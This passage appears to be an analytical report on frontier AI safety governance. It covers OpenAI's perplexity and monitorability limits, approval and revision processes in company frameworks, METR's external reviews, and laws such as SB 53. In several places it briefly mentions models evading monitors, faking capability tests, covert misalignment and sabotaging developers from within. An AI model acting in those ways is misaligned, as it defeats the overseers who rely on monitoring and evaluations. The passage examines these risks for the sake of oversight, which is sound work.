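A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores on 22 November in an essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence". The table converts the scores in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

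| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

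Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki stressed that it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for a general limit. Developers can't write a threshold for a dangerous ability nobody has thought of, but a perplexity limit could stop them before that ability appeared.

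Perplexity is probably also harder for a model to fake than a score on a test of dangerous skills, because developers can calculate it on ordinary text and the model can't refuse to answer.

Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists:

- Developers use different training data and different test texts.
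- A score doesn't translate directly into success at any particular task.
- Reasoning step by step makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest score that a model could achieve.

Scores are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the values of −ln(probability) add up to 200 for each. The score is this total divided by the number of tokens, so a model scores 0.80 if its company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.00, about the same as GPT-3.5, if the software splits it into 200. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but a model would still do better if it had trained on more text like the test.

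OpenAI's test text comes from its internal code. According to InfoCom, TechCrunch reported that outsiders can't verify the results. A shared standard would need a text that every developer could test its models on and that none of the models had trained on. It would probably also need an outside body to keep the text secret.

The most serious of Pachocki's caveats is the effect of reasoning. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from reasoning and from training after the base model was finished. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost everything OpenAI built until late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. It could also have encouraged developers to put more effort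 into reinforcement learning, the stage at which the September incident happened. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, and any limit would have to rely heavily on those.

Perplexity also can't define the limit that Altman and Brockman care about most, the point at which a model becomes too smart relative to people. It can rank models against one another, but it can't compare them with people, because how well a person guesses the next token is a poor measure of that person's intelligence.

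For the first shared threshold, Altman and Brockman would make going further depend on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. Pachocki's example is waiting for a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Monitorability is a good condition because every trigger based on behaviour or incidents depends on somebody noticing what the model does.

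The proposal is still far from a commitment. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is his forecast of where new abilities may appear, not a proposed ceiling. Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), found that he hadn't specified the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The later post by Altman and Brockman leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

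OpenAI wants the limits to be shared because, it says, its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other developers were following comparable standards. So it might not want to be the only developer that stops at a limit, but it could still publish the score at which it thinks everyone should stop and the monitoring results it would want to see before anyone went further.

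## What holds a developer to its framework

The company that writes a framework also interprets it, decides when its thresholds apply, and can rewrite it. A published policy becomes a commitment only if someone other than the people who want to release a model can tell when the company has broken it and can bring about serious consequences. That could be a board, an employee, an outside reviewer or a state attorney general. Their powers vary widely between developers.

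### Who decides inside each company

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the case | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | The teams that assess the model |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Can overrule or must also agree | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, when marginal risk plays a major role | Board, including its Safety and Security Committee | Not stated |

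Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), two executives normally make the final decision, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors, so they are probably best placed to resist commercial pressure, but they have no vote on an ordinary Risk Report.

Both bodies must approve a report if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Requiring more approval is sensible here because "others would do it anyway" is an easy excuse to accept. But the policy doesn't say who decides whether the role was major, and the two executives have an obvious reason to say it wasn't.

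The Responsible Scaling Officer also has an awkward mix of duties, because the same person approves decisions about models, decides what the policy means, and receives reports that Anthropic has broken it. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting staff complain anonymously, or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to take it to a board member. The board gets a summary of complaints every quarter, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

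At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only advises, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lets leadership decide without it. The Safety and Security Committee has more power. When Delaware's attorney general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the terms gave the committee authority to halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI can't remove that authority just by editing its framework. It's unclear whether the committee would use it against the chief executive. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle this, since Sam Altman described it as an ordinary business decision.

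Google tells readers the least about who approves its decisions. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 leaves the judgement about remaining risk to an unnamed "function", so if something goes wrong, an outsider can't tell whose approval was missing.

### Who can change the text

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Five of the policy's nine versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about five weeks apart on average.

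Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* argues that the policy depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time, and that readers should treat it as a plan of action. This is mostly right, but a public changelog does constrain Anthropic somewhat, because it has to explain each change, and critics can compare the explanation with what the company was about to release.

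The revisions have also strengthened some checks and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewer. In July, it stopped promising the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but fewer employees can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

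The harm from weakening a promise also depends on who relied on it. An employee who joined a developer because of its policy, for example, can't undo that decision when the developer announces a change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Zvi credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its old promise to stop, but he thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on and made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another's promises later.

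### What a Risk Report must contain

A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released, and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. The second group must include any model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the higher risk.

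For each threat, the report describes the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards, and the absolute risk that remains with those safeguards in place. It must also review earlier decisions and cases where Anthropic's practice differed from what the previous report described.

Anthropic's August 2026 report bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. Later claims are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. This structure lets a critic dispute one claim and see how much of the argument depends on it. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but isn't an independent opinion on whether Claude can be trusted.

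The reports can reveal lapses that outsiders could not have found. According to the personal blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, it raised its past estimate of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons, though not above "low". Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but a safeguard its policy depended on was incomplete for most of the roughly 14 months that ASL-3 had been in force by the end of the period the report covered.

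In its policy, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards a report describes "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The company could therefore weaken a safeguard, explain the change several months later, and still comply with the policy.

### When outsiders must review it

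Anthropic must commission a full outside review if a report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has passed its automated research threshold and the public version of the report is heavily redacted. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the public version is heavily redacted.

Reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it for income. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must say whether the evidence supports the report's conclusions and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one.

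The first condition is the weak point because it depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its model. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had agreed, and had heavily redacted the August report, it would have had to submit every section for review. Instead, METR reviewed the section on automated research by arrangement with the company. The Trust could also have demanded a review of the August report, but Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* noted that the Trust hadn't.

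The reviews that Anthropic has invited were critical. In its February report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, a response that most published criticism of a framework doesn't get.

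METR's November review used benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with Anthropic's researchers, and found that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as before. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying it looked as if the threshold had "already been crossed". Zvi complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

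Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a good one, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of the evidence. That works only while the reviewer is competent and free to disagree with the developer.

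Williams and Freund say that Anthropic is effectively "grading its own homework" until broader reviews become routine. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations conduct such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that a firm commitment to hire such organisations would encourage people to create them.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review can establish that the right people signed a report on time, but by design it doesn't cover whether they were right to sign it.

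### What the law requires

California's SB 53 made part of this voluntary practice mandatory. Its main rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must cover subjects including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be.

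New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's framework, but the amended law dropped that ban.

In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show that they do. A company that signs the Code must follow its own framework, but the Code also specifies much of what that framework contains.

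| | Must the developer follow its own text? | What the rules set themselves | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Subjects to cover, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Similar subjects, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it signs | Four named risks, measurable tiers, outside evaluation in most cases | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

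For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $600 million in the EU. California's law probably matters more for the publicity a case would bring and for its whistleblower protections than for its fines.

California also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or complies with its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Investors in a public company can also sue in the United States over material falsehoods in its prospectus, the type of document in which Zinner found Anthropic's announcement about automated research.

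### Why two companies keep separate documents

A law that makes a company follow its own safety framework gives the company a reason to put less in it. OpenAI and Anthropic each now keep one document for their own safety policy and another for regulators.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate framework for regulators. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and says it wants to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the most important measures for the risks it prioritises.

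There are innocent reasons for the split. The laws define catastrophic harm differently from the companies, and a single text that met every legal definition would be hard to read. But the split affects what a regulator can enforce. OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical, for instance, is in the Preparedness Framework but not in the Frontier Governance Framework, which says only that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptably high unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough.

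The duty to comply under California law most clearly covers the document a company names as its legal framework. If OpenAI broke the promise to halt, the state would probably have to argue that the promise was a misleading statement, which is harder than showing that the company ignored a clause in that framework.

The procedures for changing the two kinds of document also differ. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days. It must also assess the document at least once a year and draw up a plan to fix any failure to follow the EU Code. These routines are useful, but OpenAI can explain a change up to a month after making it, too late for anyone to object beforehand.

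### Grading a text and checking conduct

Several researchers have tried to measure how good the frameworks are. In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric with seven criteria and 21 narrower indicators. Graders mark a framework on each criterion from A, the gold standard, to F.

| What the rubric asks | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
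| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Can outsiders tell? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

"Empowerment" means that the people who carry out the framework have the authority and resources to do so. The paper that introduced the rubric suggests applying it through surveys, rounds of discussion among experts, or audits. Only an audit could cover much more than the published text. Surveys and discussions would be cheaper, but the rubric leaves experts a lot of room to disagree about whether a clause deserves a B or a C.

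In 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks on a finer scale, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on risk, said which capabilities would make them pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown dangers.

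The scores are low partly because of the standard chosen. A nuclear operator can draw on decades of failure data that an AI developer doesn't have. The 52 percent figure is still informative because reaching it would take only measures that one developer or another has already put in writing.

In the Future of Life Institute's broader index, a panel of experts grades each company on several subjects, including its safety framework. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. An overall grade is easy for the public to understand, but it can obscure a poor framework if the company does well on other subjects.

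Grading a framework's text can also give a wrong picture of what the company does. Someone who read only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have missed the monitoring and reviews that the company added in the autumn of 2026. It is more dangerous to give a high grade to a company that has written an excellent policy but ignores it.

Outsiders need access to a company to check whether it follows its framework. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against them. METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Amodei says that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They should be able to see whether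 monitoring is running on the day they visit, which they couldn't establish from documents alone.

### Disputes about whether companies kept their word

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, one of the first public accusations of this kind. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including by outside testers. The commitments include transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a model, so they don't settle whether Google published too late. The critics still had a reasonable complaint, because millions of people can use a model labelled experimental before anyone outside the company has read about its risks.

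In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required at High cyber capability, and had therefore broken California's new law. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to act alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability and was confident that it had complied.

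OpenAI both wrote the ambiguous sentence and chose the reading that allowed the release. That reading was possible, since the framework links the danger to long autonomous work. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

Anthropic has reported some of its own failures, including late tests and missing elicitation in 2024. It concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and more flexible rules. The company had fair reasons for loosening the rules, but a developer's compliance will appear to improve every year if it relaxes the rules it fails to meet.

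In May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the level's security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. This change is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were a likelier danger than theft. It also said that, for its automated research threshold, the danger came mainly from a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

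According to the published record, Anthropic broke no rule. It amended the policy, recorded the change and then met the amended standard. An auditor checking procedures would probably have approved this. But people who had relied on the earlier standard got less protection than they had reason to expect, and they learned this about a week before it mattered. A required notice period before any loosening took effect would have given them time to object, and would have been a small burden on Anthropic if its reasons were sound.

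### What Amodei would add

Anthropic's own proposals for legislation have become more demanding. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, builds on the published frameworks that California and New York already require, and would add risk reports and independent evaluation. The Decoder reports that developers would have to publish the reports at least every six months and hire evaluators with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. Assigning them would remove a weakness in its own safety policy, under which Anthropic picks the reviewer and the Trust approves the choice.

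Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government body, or a third party that it authorises, would test models and audit developers, and the authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release.
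- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- After a large jump in ability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Models that reach set levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities could stop training or deployment if they didn't.

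The fifth principle would turn the basic idea of a safety framework into law, and someone other than the developer would decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Amodei would also keep existing civil liability, so a company that followed every rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could set stricter rules in many areas.

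Some critics think this is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* cites AI safety experts who argue that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. It also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". If no existing safeguard would be adequate for such a system, a rule that lets developers continue once they satisfy a regulator depends heavily on the regulator never being fooled.

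The plan needs a regulator with unusual skills. By Cotra's account, METR took a few months to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it had deep access and the company's cooperation. A public agency would have to do comparable work on several developers at once, including some that didn't want it there. Under the proposed waiting period, it would have 60 to 90 days unless it asked for more.
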